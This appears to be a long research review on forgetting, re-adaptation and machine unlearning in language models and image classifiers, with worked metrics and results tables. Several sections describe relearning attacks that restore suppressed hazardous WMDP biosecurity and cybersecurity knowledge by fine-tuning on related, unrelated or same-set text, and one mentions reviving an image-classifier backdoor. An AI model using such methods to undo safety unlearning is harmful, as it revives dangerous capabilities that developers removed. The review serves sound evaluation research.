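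The two groups also differ on the role of the embeddings, which Zheng and colleagues consider important for task alignment. Palit and colleagues restored one set of weights at a time to its values from before fine-tuning. Restoring the embeddings removed only 2% of the shared shift, while restoring the attention weights that write information into the hidden states removed 84%.

### A pretrained language model

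The next test used OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights that had learned from ordinary text. The old facts were 422 real-world facts, such as where a company has its headquarters, and the model recalled 87% of them before fine-tuning. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned it on one of two kinds of new facts, again without replay. One kind gave invented people random employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages. The other named the manufacturers of real but little-known products. Both kinds had answers that began with different tokens from the old ones, so training on them could not directly reinforce an old answer.

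Comparing these two kinds of facts tests a prediction of the theory. An invented person's name gives no clue to their employer, so the model has to learn each fact separately, and the shared shift should eventually interfere. A product's name often gives a clue to its manufacturer, as a car model does to its carmaker. The shared shift can therefore keep helping with the new facts, so training should not reverse it.

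The results agreed with the prediction. With invented people, recall of the old facts dropped to 28% and then partly recovered, but with real products it kept declining even after the model had learned every new fact.

Palit and colleagues then tried to remove the shift from the weights. In their theory, the shared push dominates the early weight changes, so it should lie mostly along the strongest single direction of each change. They subtracted the component along this direction from the change in each of 112 weight matrices. This component accounted for about 15% of the squared size of a typical change.

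| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | After removing the strongest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% |

Removing the strongest direction restored most of the lost recall in all four cases, including for real products, where continued training never restored it. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. For invented people, recall started at 87%, and the edit reversed 83% of the drop at step 80 and 65% at step 400. Some of the remaining loss may also be reversible, because the strongest direction may not contain the whole shift.

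The edit also removed some of the new learning. At step 400, recall of the new facts fell from 90% to 40% for invented people and from 100% to 66% for products. But the edit did more than return the model to an earlier point in fine-tuning. Palit and colleagues compared edited and unedited models that recalled equally many new product facts. When both recalled 34% of them, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited one 73%.

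This is good evidence that much of the old knowledge was still in the weights of a realistic model. The evidence about why it returned in one case and not the other is weaker. Palit and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of new facts differ in other ways too, and that they studied only one pretrained model. They also describe their associative memory as deliberately extreme and expect recovery through normalization to be weaker on real data, though the collapse itself may be more general.

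### What this means for re-adaptation

Fine-tuning can lower a score through both a reversible shift and erosion of knowledge, and their shares of the drop change as training continues. In the associative memory, accuracy on the old facts fell to a low of 17%, then rose to 55% about 1,000 steps later. Removing the shared shift raised these figures to 100% and 91%, so the later model had lost more knowledge despite its higher score.

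The result of re-adaptation therefore depends on which checkpoint is tested. A checkpoint from when performance was near its lowest may recover almost all of what was lost, while a later checkpoint from the same run may recover less, despite scoring higher before re-adaptation. Researchers can see this difference by testing checkpoints throughout fine-tuning, as Zheng and colleagues did.

The score can also rise during re-adaptation for reasons other than the recovery data, since training on new facts alone can bring old ones back. To test a claim that the recovery data restored a lost question format, one can continue the original fine-tuning for as many steps as the re-adaptation takes, as a simple control. If the score rises just as much, the recovery data made no special contribution.

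Fine-tuning can even improve recall of facts that no shift had hidden. In OLMo, recall of the old facts rose from 87% to about 93% during the first 25 to 30 steps, before the collapse. For every fact the model newly got right, the correct answer had already ranked first among the possible answers, but the model had been choosing a continuation that wasn't an answer. The new training documents always put the answer right after the relation, which made answers in general more likely. The recovery rate takes such gains into account because the undamaged model gets the same re-adaptation.

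The shared shift also helps explain how training on some old facts can bring back others, as in Hinton and Plaut's network. Palit and colleagues replayed 16 of the 128 old facts while their associative memory learned the new ones. When accuracy was lowest, the memory recalled 50% of the old facts that were not replayed, compared with 17% without replay. By the end of fine-tuning, when erosion mattered more, the difference had shrunk to 62% compared with 54%. Replaying a single fact had almost no effect, because training soon corrected that fact through its own key and then stopped correcting the shared shift. Re-adaptation on too few facts could fail for the same reason, even if all the tested facts are still in the weights.

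## Choosing training data that cannot teach the tested answers

In the biography experiment, learning one person's birthday could not help a model work out another's. Ordinary facts, however, can be related. Juan Carlos became king of Spain two days after Franco died, so training a model on the date of one event could help it answer a question about the other.

Most work on this problem comes from research on unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model, such as private data or knowledge useful for building weapons. Researchers often test unlearning by retraining the model to see if the knowledge returns. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that some of these tests add so much new information that they may teach the model that knowledge again.

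The table ranks four kinds of recovery data by how much each could teach the model about the tested item, the birth year of an invented person named Aidan Li.

| Recovery data | Example | Could it teach the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The tested items themselves | Aidan Li was born in 1965 | Yes, directly |
| Other items from the same set | Alla Nelles was born in 1936 | Only if the facts are connected |
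| Related public text | An article about Li's school years | Possibly, through hints |
| Unrelated text or tasks | A recipe | Hardly |

The order can change with the material. For random birthdays, other people's birth years are safer than an article about Li.

If researchers retrain on the tested items, only the speed of relearning is evidence of whether the loss was reversible, as in Hetherington and Seidenberg's experiment with sums. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) objects that this evidence lacks a reliable baseline, because nobody knows how many training steps would indicate that a fact was hidden rather than gone. Retraining data can also contain the tested answers by accident. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) points out that an earlier study retrained a model on the first three Harry Potter books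 and then asked it questions that the books answer, such as who Harry's friends are.

Safer data have a drawback too: they may be too different from the tested items to remove whatever is blocking access.

### Removal as zero mutual information

Deeb and Roger start with a strict definition of removal. In their example, someone trains one model in our world, where the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and another in an imagined world where it was founded in 1949 and every document says so. They then apply the same unlearning method to both models. If the method removes the fact, nobody can tell from the final weights which world a model came from. The weights may still differ because training involves chance, but not in any way that depends on the founding date.

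In symbols, let Y be the answer, θ the weights after the original training, and U the unlearning method. Unlearning has removed the answer if and only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition covers only questions that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone who knows roughly what the organization is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, but general knowledge does not settle the choice between 1948 and 1949.

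Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real language model, but a successful attack puts a lower limit on it. If two answers are equally likely, learning which is correct gives one bit of information. By a standard result in information theory, someone who uses the weights to answer such questions correctly 80% of the time has extracted at least 0.28 bits per question. An attack that does no better than chance sets no upper limit, because a better attack might succeed.

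### Retraining on some facts and testing others

To estimate what unlearning leaves in the weights, Deeb and Roger collect facts that are as independent of one another as possible and randomly divide them into two sets, T (the recovery data) and V (the tested items). They apply unlearning to both sets. An imagined attacker then receives the model and the facts in T, and tries to recover the facts in V.

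The attack, called retraining on T, fine-tunes the model on T. The same unlearning run suppressed both T and V, so making T accessible again may make V accessible too. Because the facts are independent, training on T should not teach V, which lets the attacker train for much longer than would be safe if the data overlapped.

They built four sets of multiple-choice questions with four options each:

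- Years: major events of the 20th century and the years in which they happened.
- MMLU: questions from a widely used exam-style benchmark. Deeb and Roger grouped its subjects into ten categories with little in common and put whole categories into T or V.
- WMDP-Deduped: questions about biosecurity and cybersecurity from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The original often asked about the same fact twice and included skill-based questions. Aggressive filtering reduced 3,260 questions to 785.
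- Random Birthdays: invented names with random birth years. The model had to learn these by fine-tuning before anyone could make it unlearn them, whereas it had learned the other three kinds of facts in pretraining.

In each experiment, T had 628 questions and V had 157. Deeb and Roger used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, because unlearning should remove a fact regardless of how it is phrased.

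They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion weights. Gradient difference reverses ordinary training on the unwanted facts while continuing it on material the model should keep:

loss = −(loss on unwanted facts) + α × (loss on material to keep)

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the model's hidden states towards a random direction on the unwanted material and tries to leave them unchanged on other material. The third method, random incorrect answer, trains the model on sentences that state the wrong options. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes methods meant to remove knowledge from methods meant only to suppress it. It classifies gradient difference as a removal method and the other two as suppression methods.

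For pretrained knowledge, this difference in aims hardly mattered. The recovery rate, which compares each unlearned model with the original after both are retrained on T, was above 88% for all three methods. Deeb and Roger limited the damage to other knowledge to 5% in these runs, so the unlearning might have been too weak. But retraining still restored much of the unlearned knowledge when they used RMU on Years so aggressively that accuracy on material the model should have kept fell to 25%.

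### Correcting the recovery rate for chance

Random guessing gets about a quarter of four-choice questions right, so the recovery rate cannot normally fall to zero. For example, suppose the original model has the knowledge to answer 60% of the questions and guesses the rest. It scores 70%, including 10 percentage points from correct guesses. If unlearning then destroys all of that knowledge, the unlearned model scores 25%, and its recovery rate is 25/70, or 36%.

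The correction is to subtract chance from both scores:

corrected recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy − chance) / (original model's accuracy − chance)

| Knowledge that survived (illustrative) | Accuracy after retraining | Recovery rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 36% | 0% |
| Half | 47.5% | 68% | 50% |
| 81% | 61.6% | 88% | 81% |
| All | 70% | 100% | 100% |

The correction lowers the recovery rate from 88% to 81% in this example, which hardly changes the conclusion about pretrained knowledge. It matters more when the original model is weaker. If the original had scored only 50%, the correction would lower the rate from 88% to 76%.

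Subtracting the score of a control model that never learned the answers is safer than subtracting chance accuracy, which is not always the right amount. Deeb and Roger ran this control for Random Birthdays by retraining a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and its highest accuracy was 31.2%.

The score of 31.2% may still be due to chance. It corresponds to 49 correct answers out of 157, about ten more than expected from guessing. Deeb and Roger normally try six learning rates, measure accuracy after each of six passes through the data, and report the best result. The highest of 36 noisy scores will usually be a few points above their average. This selection also slightly raises the unlearned models' scores, which is another reason to treat the control in exactly the same way.

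They report no check like this for the other three datasets. Such a check would be hard to run because any capable language model's training data already covers Spanish kings and computer security. For these datasets, the claim that T could not teach V depends on how they grouped and filtered the questions.

### Reading the result for birthdays

For Random Birthdays, Deeb and Roger found a high recovery rate after RMU but rates below 35% after gradient difference and random incorrect answer. These lower rates are compatible with no recovery at all, so they don't show that up to a third of the knowledge survived. If the original model answers nearly every birthday question correctly, a recovery rate below 35% means an accuracy below about 35%, and the model that never saw the birthdays reached 31.2%. Subtracting 31.2% from this accuracy and from the original model's leaves a corrected recovery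 rate of at most about 5%. Subtracting 25% instead gives at most about 13%. Deeb and Roger put the uncertainty in their accuracies at up to 5.5 percentage points, which is more than the difference between 35% and 31.2%.

They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which would make the facts easier to remove. They therefore recommend testing unlearning methods on pretrained knowledge, though their evidence includes only one fine-tuned dataset.

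The result was also sensitive to duplicate names in the dataset. In an earlier version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining on T did recover the information. A reviewer asked about the duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery after gradient difference and random incorrect answer disappeared. They don't explain why a few duplicates mattered so much. A second, different birthday for the same name would not simply reveal the tested one.

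Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, later ran the same kind of test on a version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions. Before unlearning, the model answered 99.3% of the birthday questions correctly. Gradient difference lowered its accuracy to 64.9%, and retraining on T raised it to 80.2%. The random incorrect answer method gave similar figures, 61.7% and 73.8%. These numbers don't directly contradict the earlier ones, because the unlearning was much less effective here. But Guo and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, which is gradient difference without the term that protects other knowledge. It lowered accuracy to 23.5%, about the level of guessing, and retraining brought it back to 87.2%. Facts learned by fine-tuning can therefore survive unlearning that appears complete.

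Guo and colleagues measure recovery as the rise in accuracy during retraining, which can mislead. On the birthdays, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 78.3% with an older method called NPO (negative preference optimization), and from 36.9% to 43.9% with their own new method. Both gains were 7.0 points, but only the NPO model ended up giving most of the birthdays correctly. Comparing the score after retraining with the original model's score is more informative than measuring the rise.

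### A model made to hide facts

Retraining on T recovers the facts in V only if whatever hides the facts in T also hides those in V. If a model has learned a general habit of not answering birthday questions, retraining should easily undo it. Deeb and Roger wanted a harder case, so they made a model that withheld some people's birthdays but still gave others'.

They taught the model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers until it reached 98% accuracy. They then froze those layers and used gradient difference on the second half to suppress the birthdays of one group and keep those of another. The birthdays must still have been in the weights, because the layers that had learned them did not change. Putting the original second half back would have restored them all.

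After unlearning, the model's accuracy was 35% on the hidden birthdays and 82% on the ones it was supposed to keep. Retraining on some of the hidden birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%, about the same as on the kept birthdays. The test therefore recovered knowledge that was certainly in the model.

But in this one artificial case, a single training run hid all the facts in the same half of the network, so they may still have had a lot in common. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that if each fact were hidden in a separate place, such as a different layer, retraining on T might fail to recover V even though the model still contained every fact. This problem would apply to the fact-specific changes that Palit and colleagues describe, but not to the shared shift.

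The method also needs knowledge that comes in separate pieces. One can put half of a list of dates in T and the other half in V. Programming ability is hard to divide this way because practice on some programming tasks improves performance on others, even in a model that has lost nothing.

### Related public text

An attacker may not have any of the facts that a developer removed, so Hu and colleagues asked whether publicly available text on the same subject would be enough to recover them. Their experiments vary considerably in how well they rule out new learning.

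In the cleanest example, Hu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to memorise eight paragraphs of a Harry Potter novel, used unlearning to suppress them, and then retrained the model on general facts that GPT-4 had written about the three main characters. Given the first half of a passage, the retrained model could sometimes complete it word for word. Facts about Harry's scar and Hermione's wand cannot teach a model the exact wording of an unrelated paragraph. To check this, Hu and colleagues trained a model that had not memorised the paragraphs on the same facts. The overlap between its output and the original wording was 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as without that training.

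They ran a similar check with invented authors. A small model learned about the authors and their books, then unlearned them. The recovery data named only one book per author, and the test asked for the others. A model trained on the recovery data alone never named a correct book. The unlearned model passed 40% of the tests after 30 steps, 30% after 48 and 20% after 60. In one case it gave a wrong title after 15 steps, the correct one after 30, and an invented one after 48 that resembled the title in the recovery data. This experiment belongs with those that use other items from the same set. It also suggests that re-adaptation can run for too long, and that scoring only the final model may miss a recovery.

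The evidence on hazardous knowledge is weaker. Hu and colleagues picked questions from WMDP and had GPT-4 write at least three paragraphs of general background for each. They told it to leave out the answer, then had it check the text and remove any answer it found. This check should catch direct statements, but it may miss a paragraph that makes the right answer easy to infer. For this experiment, they don't report what the background text would teach a model that lacked the knowledge.

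The scoring adds to this doubt. GPT-4 graded free-form answers from 1 to 10, and for one unlearning method the average rose from 1.27 to 6.2 after retraining. Before retraining, many of the answers were strings of repeated fragments, so some of the gain may just reflect a return to readable English. For example, one retrained model got a 6 when it answered a question about how someone could compromise a smart home with a general essay on smart homes that mentioned hacked door locks.

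Multiple-choice questions reduce this problem. Accuracy on them rose from 24.67% to 47.79% after training on English background text and to 43.76% after training on German background text. Training on gibberish barely changed it (25.05%). The comparison didn't include readable text on another subject, so it can't show whether the training text had to be related to the questions or only meaningful.

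The question format can also determine whether recovery appears at all. After RMU, training on the background text raised multiple-choice accuracy from 31% to 48%, close to the original 52%. But the average grade for written answers rose only from 1.89 to 2.24, compared with 5.92 originally, because the model still mostly repeated the same token. A test based on these written answers alone would have missed most of the surviving knowledge. When Hu and colleagues zeroed the RMU-altered layer before retraining, the grade rose to 4.84.

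### Unrelated text

Doshi and Stickland supplied the missing comparison in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024). They applied RMU and another method, LLMU, to two language models and then fine-tuned them on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions.

| Model and method | Original | After unlearning | After training on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
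| Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 66.2% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 72.0% |

These scores come from 1,000 training steps, but in most cases 100 were enough for a full recovery. Doshi and Stickland don't report removing biology from the web text, so it could have contained a few of the answers. But 100 steps of training on it are very unlikely to have taught a model hundreds of specialised answers, and cybersecurity scores recovered just as fully.

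A model that knew no biology should score about 25% on four-choice questions by guessing, but the models scored far lower after unlearning because they often gave no usable answer. When Llama 3 did answer after LLMU, it was right 59% of the time, so much of the drop came from failing to answer rather than from missing knowledge. This probably explains why training on any ordinary text could restore its score. After RMU, the same model was right only 30% of the time when it answered, so its knowledge was better hidden, yet training on web text restored its score too.

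Unrelated text is therefore the most convincing recovery data when it restores performance. When it doesn't, researchers can retrain the model on other items from the same set as the tested ones. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) uses both approaches. It retrains an unlearned model on 10% or 30% of the unlearned material and tests it on the rest, and separately retrains the unlearned model on 1,000 general instructions.

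### Shared topic and shared form

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that unequal training partly explains why text on the same topic seemed best at bringing knowledge back. A 2025 benchmark had found that related text worked best, but it trained for one pass through each dataset, and the datasets differed in size. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and compared the best scores, most of the advantage disappeared. On Harry Potter questions, even "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text on the characters. They measured recovery by how much the retrained model's wording overlapped with the original model's answers, so part of it may again be a return to normal sentences.

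In their more specific experiment with invented authors, the tested items asked for an author's full name, given a birthplace and date of birth. One set of recovery data asked other questions about the same authors. A second set asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the tested items. The second set restored far more of the tested names. In one comparison, it restored names within a few steps, while the first set restored none.

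This is surprising because the questions about the same authors contained the tested names. For example, one asks where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the tested item asks for the name of the author born in that place on a given date. So the data that nearly stated the answer helped less than data that could not have taught it.

Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning had suppressed the standard phrasing of the answers ("The full name of the author is...") more than the names themselves. Training the model on answers about other people that used the same phrasing brought the names back. When they reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning, unlearning had to suppress the names directly, and after 50 unlearning steps, training on the same recovery data no longer restored any names.

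This supports the design of re-adaptation, at least for separate facts. T contains questions of the same form as the tested ones, but about independent facts. The tested answers are hard to learn from such questions, which are also well suited to removing a shared obstacle.

### Newer unlearning methods

The 2024 results showed that the methods then in common use mostly hid pretrained knowledge. Later methods do much better on the same kind of test. Guo and colleagues look for the layers that seem to hold most of the unwanted knowledge, place them back in the original model and repeat the unlearning there. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* that older methods mainly change the few directions along which hidden states vary most, and that retraining often undoes more than 90% of the change in those directions. Their best combination of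 techniques concentrates on the other directions.

The table gives accuracy on V after retraining on T. The corrected rates assume that chance is 25%.

| Study and questions | Original model | RMU | Newer method | Corrected rate, RMU | Corrected rate, newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, WMDP | 65.6% | 64.9% | 38.8% | 98% | 34% |
| Guo and colleagues, Years | 63.2% | 68.3% | 36.0% | 113% | 29% |
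| Xiao and colleagues, WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 54.6% | 31.6% | 91% | 20% |
| Xiao and colleagues, WMDP biology | 64.0% | 49.8% | 26.4% | 64% | 4% |
| Xiao and colleagues, Years | 68.4% | 64.3% | 30.9% | 91% | 14% |

These rates are approximate because the original model's score comes from before any retraining, which is how RMU can reach 113%.

The improvement is too large for this to explain. Retraining on T recovered most of the lost accuracy after RMU, but a third or less after the newer methods, and almost none in biology. However, Xiao and colleagues deliberately chose changes that retraining is slow to reverse. The low scores after these changes may mean that the facts are gone, or that training on T no longer undoes whatever is hiding them.

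## Comparing recovery with a model that never learned the material

Random birthdays are nearly impossible to guess, but on other material, a model that never learned the tested facts can do surprisingly well after retraining.

Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, measured this in image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into categories. They trained models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, leaving out a different category each time. They then retrained only the last layer of each model, using random lists of numbers in place of the input that layer normally receives from photographs. They took the lists each model classified with the least confidence and labelled them as the missing category. To protect the other nine categories, they also included the lists it classified with the most confidence, labelled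 with the model's own predictions. On average, accuracy on real photographs of the missing category rose from 0% to 33%.

The models can't have retained information about dogs, because they had never been trained on them. But the features that distinguish cats, deer and horses are probably also useful for recognising dogs, so the last layer may have needed only a rough training signal.

Dehghani and colleagues also gave the same retraining to models that had seen all ten categories and then unlearned one. The original models recognised 95% of the photographs in that category.

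| Model | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Never saw the category | 0% | 33% |
| Unlearned by ordinary fine-tuning | 0% | 32% |
| Unlearned by Negative Gradient+ | 0% | 23% |
| Unlearned by DELETE | 0% | 95% |
| Unlearned by Bad Teacher | 1% | 96% |

The 32% in the second row is no evidence that any of the knowledge survived, because the control in the first row did just as well. Without that control, the 32% would suggest that about a third had survived. The recoveries after DELETE and Bad Teacher are far above the control, so they are good evidence that some knowledge survived.

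A single control model may be unusually good or bad by chance, so Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, recommend training several from scratch with different seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training, and checking whether the unlearned model falls within their range. In one experiment, they trained image classifiers with a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model give an attacker's chosen answer, and then edited the last layer so that the pattern rarely worked. One training step on 128 images, eight of which contained the pattern, restored the backdoor. A control model that had never had the backdoor still hardly responded to the pattern.

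The control can also score higher than the unlearned models. *UNO* (2025) compares image generators that had unlearned some of their training material with generators that had never been trained on it. After the same retraining, every unlearned model produced more of the unlearned material than the control did for celebrity faces, but less for handwritten digits. A model that scores below the control may still have the knowledge, since unlearning may have made it harder to retrain.

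### Three histories for the same fact

A fair control for a language model must be as familiar with the names, answer words and question format as the model under test. Zhou built such a control for 576 invented facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with about 1.5 billion weights.

Each fact links an invented name to one of eight possible answers, for example "Myrorak's element is zoridium". There were six kinds of question, and each of the 48 answers belonged to twelve names. Zhou left out any fact for which the untrained model already ranked the correct answer first. The model then learned about each name in one of three ways, which Zhou calls histories:

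| History | First statement | Second statement |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |
| Control | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha | Dalooq's element is zoridium |
| Wrong | Myrorak's element is queltrium | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |

The model saw each statement in five wordings. Under the Control history, it saw "Myrorak" and "zoridium" but never the connection between them. Under the Wrong history, it was trained to answer the question about Myrorak's element but learned the wrong answer.

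Some facts are easier to learn than others, so Zhou compared different copies of the model on the same fact, varying which history the fact had in each copy. In the main experiment, each fact had the Learned history in one copy and the Control history in another. A second experiment used three copies and added the Wrong history, still comparing two copies at a time.

All copies then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, without repeating the old ones. After 100 steps, Zhou retrained them on one old fact at a time, always starting from the same checkpoint. Each run used two new sentences that stated the fact, such as "Relearn: the element of Myrorak is zoridium", and tested the fact with prompts in other wordings. Because these sentences contain the answer, only the speed of relearning matters.

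### The savings score

Zhou first calculates how strongly the model favours the correct answer over the other seven. Let p be the correct answer's share of the total probability that the model gives to all eight. The score is the logarithm of the odds:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

A model with no preference among the eight possible answers gives the correct one a share of 1/8, so L is ln(1/7), or about −1.9 nats. An increase of one nat multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 2.7. The score counts only these eight answers, which keeps out general changes in the model's style.

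The gain after u training updates is the rise in L since the start of retraining:

g(u) = L(u) − L(0)

Zhou averages the gain after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates, and subtracts the Control average from the Learned average:

savings = average gain (Learned) − average gain (Control)

This is a difference of differences. The first subtraction removes each model's starting level, and the second removes the gain any model would get from the same training.

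In an example calculation for Myrorak with made-up numbers, the model with the Learned history starts with a share of about 20% for zoridium (L = −1.4), and the one with the Control history starts with about 14% (L = −1.8).

| Updates | L, Learned | Gain, Learned | L, Control | Gain, Control | Difference in gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.4 | – | −1.8 | – | – |
| 1 | −0.3 | 1.1 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
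| 2 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 0.2 |
| 16 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | | 4.18 | | 4.00 | 0.18 |

The savings are 0.18 nats. After two updates, the Learned model is ahead by 0.7 nats, but it was already ahead by 0.4 before retraining, so only 0.3 counts towards the savings.

The savings score is informative only once a model has forgotten enough to have room to improve, so it doesn't measure how much the model knows. Before the stream of new facts, when the models still knew the facts with the Learned history, average savings were −4.89 nats because the models had almost no room to improve on those facts but a lot on the Control facts.

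### How much prior learning saved

Zhou used 384 of the facts to choose the settings and kept the other 192 for the final test. On those 192, savings averaged 0.177 nats across three training seeds (0.160, 0.209 and 0.162), and each seed's 95% confidence interval excluded zero. These intervals reflect variation between facts. Three seeds are too few to show how much the result varies between training runs.

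Savings of 0.177 nats are small. They mean that, averaged over the five measurements, the odds of the correct answer grew by a factor about 1.2 times as large with the Learned history as with the Control history. In the worked example, the odds grew more than fiftyfold with either history.

To express the savings as training time, Zhou also taught the model 192 facts that it had never seen in any form. The correct answer took a median of 3.7 to 4.0 updates to reach a 90% share. Facts with the Learned history got there about 0.69 updates sooner than facts with the Control history, saving about 18% of the updates needed to learn a new fact. Like Ebbinghaus's comparison with a new poem, this shows how much work the earlier learning spared. The estimate is less certain than the figure in nats because the new facts differed from the facts they were compared with, and for one seed the interval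 included zero. Zhou also measured the models after two and four updates but not after three, so the fractional updates are interpolated.

Practice with the question probably doesn't explain the savings. Both the Learned and the Wrong models had practised answering questions about Myrorak's element, and the Control models had not. If practice alone helped, the Wrong models should have relearned faster than the Control models, but the difference was −0.002 nats.

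This result doesn't fully rule out an effect of practice, because learning a wrong answer may also slow a model down. Suppose practice adds 0.10 nats to the savings and a competing answer removes 0.10. The Wrong and Control models would then tie, and only 0.07 of the 0.17 nats that the Learned models saved would come from having known the fact. Zhou acknowledges that the Wrong history mixes these two effects. A better control would train the model on the question without consistently teaching any one answer.

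### The lead before retraining

After the stream of new facts and before retraining, the Learned models were still ahead of the Control models by 0.38 to 0.43 nats, more than twice the savings. Subtracting the starting levels removes this lead from the score, but a model might improve faster just because it starts ahead.

Zhou checked this in two ways. First, Zhou plotted the savings for each fact against the Learned model's lead on that fact and estimated the savings with no lead. This estimate was positive for every seed. Second, Zhou fitted a curve of gain against starting level for each history and compared the curves at the same starting level. The differences were 0.222, 0.264 and 0.248 nats, all larger than the unadjusted savings. The lead therefore probably didn't create the effect. But both methods are unreliable where few facts from the two histories have similar starting levels,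 and they can adjust only for differences that Zhou measured.

Zhou had hoped to avoid the problem by retraining at a point where the two kinds of model behaved the same. Zhou planned to treat them as equivalent if their difference in log-odds and their Jensen–Shannon distance both fell below fixed limits. The Jensen–Shannon distance is zero when two models give every answer the same probability. Its limit was 0.03, but the smallest distance between Learned and Control models was about 0.042.

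The limit was too strict. Zhou compared models with the same history that differed only in their training seed, and even these were 0.040 apart. Under this limit, two models that had learned exactly the same things would have counted as different. Researchers can avoid this mistake by measuring the normal variation between seeds before they set a limit.

Forcing the models to forget more didn't help either. Training them on wrong answers at a high learning rate reduced the lead to about 0.09 nats, but only by damaging both models so badly that they were guessing. The smallest lead measured also depended on how often Zhou tested the models. With widely spaced checkpoints, it appeared to be 1.1 to 1.5 nats, at step 250, but closer spacing revealed the much smaller lead between steps 75 and 125.

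### Matching behaviour before retraining

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made a model that had learned Korean behave almost exactly like one that never had. They trained one small language model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then used distillation, training the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages until the two models' predictions were nearly identical.

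Lee and colleagues trained a formerly bilingual model and a model that had never learned Korean on Korean text, and the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. They found the same with arithmetic, using one model that had learned all four operations and another that had learned only addition and subtraction. The model that had previously learned the material was faster at all ten learning rates they tried.

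Lee and colleagues also trained a new, randomly initialized network to copy the English-only model on the same text. Although this network had processed Korean text too, it later learned Korean at about the same speed as the English-only model. The copying process itself therefore doesn't explain the difference, so the advantage must have come from what remained in the bilingual model's weights.

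A further experiment supports this explanation. Lee and colleagues started with models that had unlearned Korean, shrank their weights and added random noise:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × noise

Here α sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. Distillation was then used to restore the models' English. The larger α was, the more slowly the models relearned Korean.

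These experiments avoid the problem of the remaining lead, but they cannot show what kind of knowledge survived. A model that once knew Korean may keep common words, grammar and facts, and any of these could speed up relearning. Zhou's design is better for isolating a single fact, while Lee and colleagues' is better for ruling out visible differences before retraining. An ideal experiment would combine the two designs. Both are easier to run with small models or invented facts, because retraining a large language model from scratch without some piece of ordinary knowledge is very expensive.

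### Small savings and near-complete recovery

The 18% savings and the 96% recovery in the biography experiment by Zheng and colleagues measure different things, so they don't conflict.

| | Biography experiment | Savings experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery data | Questions about other people | Sentences that state the tested fact |
| Measure | Accuracy after retraining | Speed of relearning |
| Never-learned model | Would score close to zero | Usually learns the fact in about four updates |
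| Result | 96% accuracy | About 18% fewer updates |

The final score in the biography experiment measures how many facts the model could still use. In Zhou's experiment, a final score would be almost uninformative because even facts the model never learned reach a high probability within a few updates.

The 18% therefore doesn't mean that 18% of the knowledge survived. A fact could be intact but hidden, and relearning it directly might be barely faster than learning it from scratch, because a single fact is so quick to teach. The 96% doesn't show how much training the earlier learning saved, either.

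The savings stayed between 0.18 and 0.21 nats from step 50 to step 250 of the stream, even though the Learned models' lead shrank and then grew again. So the drop in a model's score didn't predict how much faster it would relearn.

To connect the two measures, researchers could retrain Zhou's models on some of the facts with the Learned history and test them on the rest. The facts with the Control history would show how much improvement to expect without prior knowledge.

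### Counting each question separately

A model can return to its old average score without getting the same questions right. Suppose it answers 70 of 100 questions correctly both before fine-tuning and after re-adaptation. It may still miss ten of the 70 questions it originally got right, or one in seven, and make up the difference with ten it originally got wrong.

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) counted how often answers changed between right and wrong during ordinary further training, without a recovery run. In one comparison, they tested a 14-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 Coder, a programming model, before and after it was trained to follow instructions. Its overall score, corrected for guessing, fell only from 66.2% to 65.8%, but its answers went from right to wrong on 8.9% of the questions and from wrong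 to right on 8.6%.

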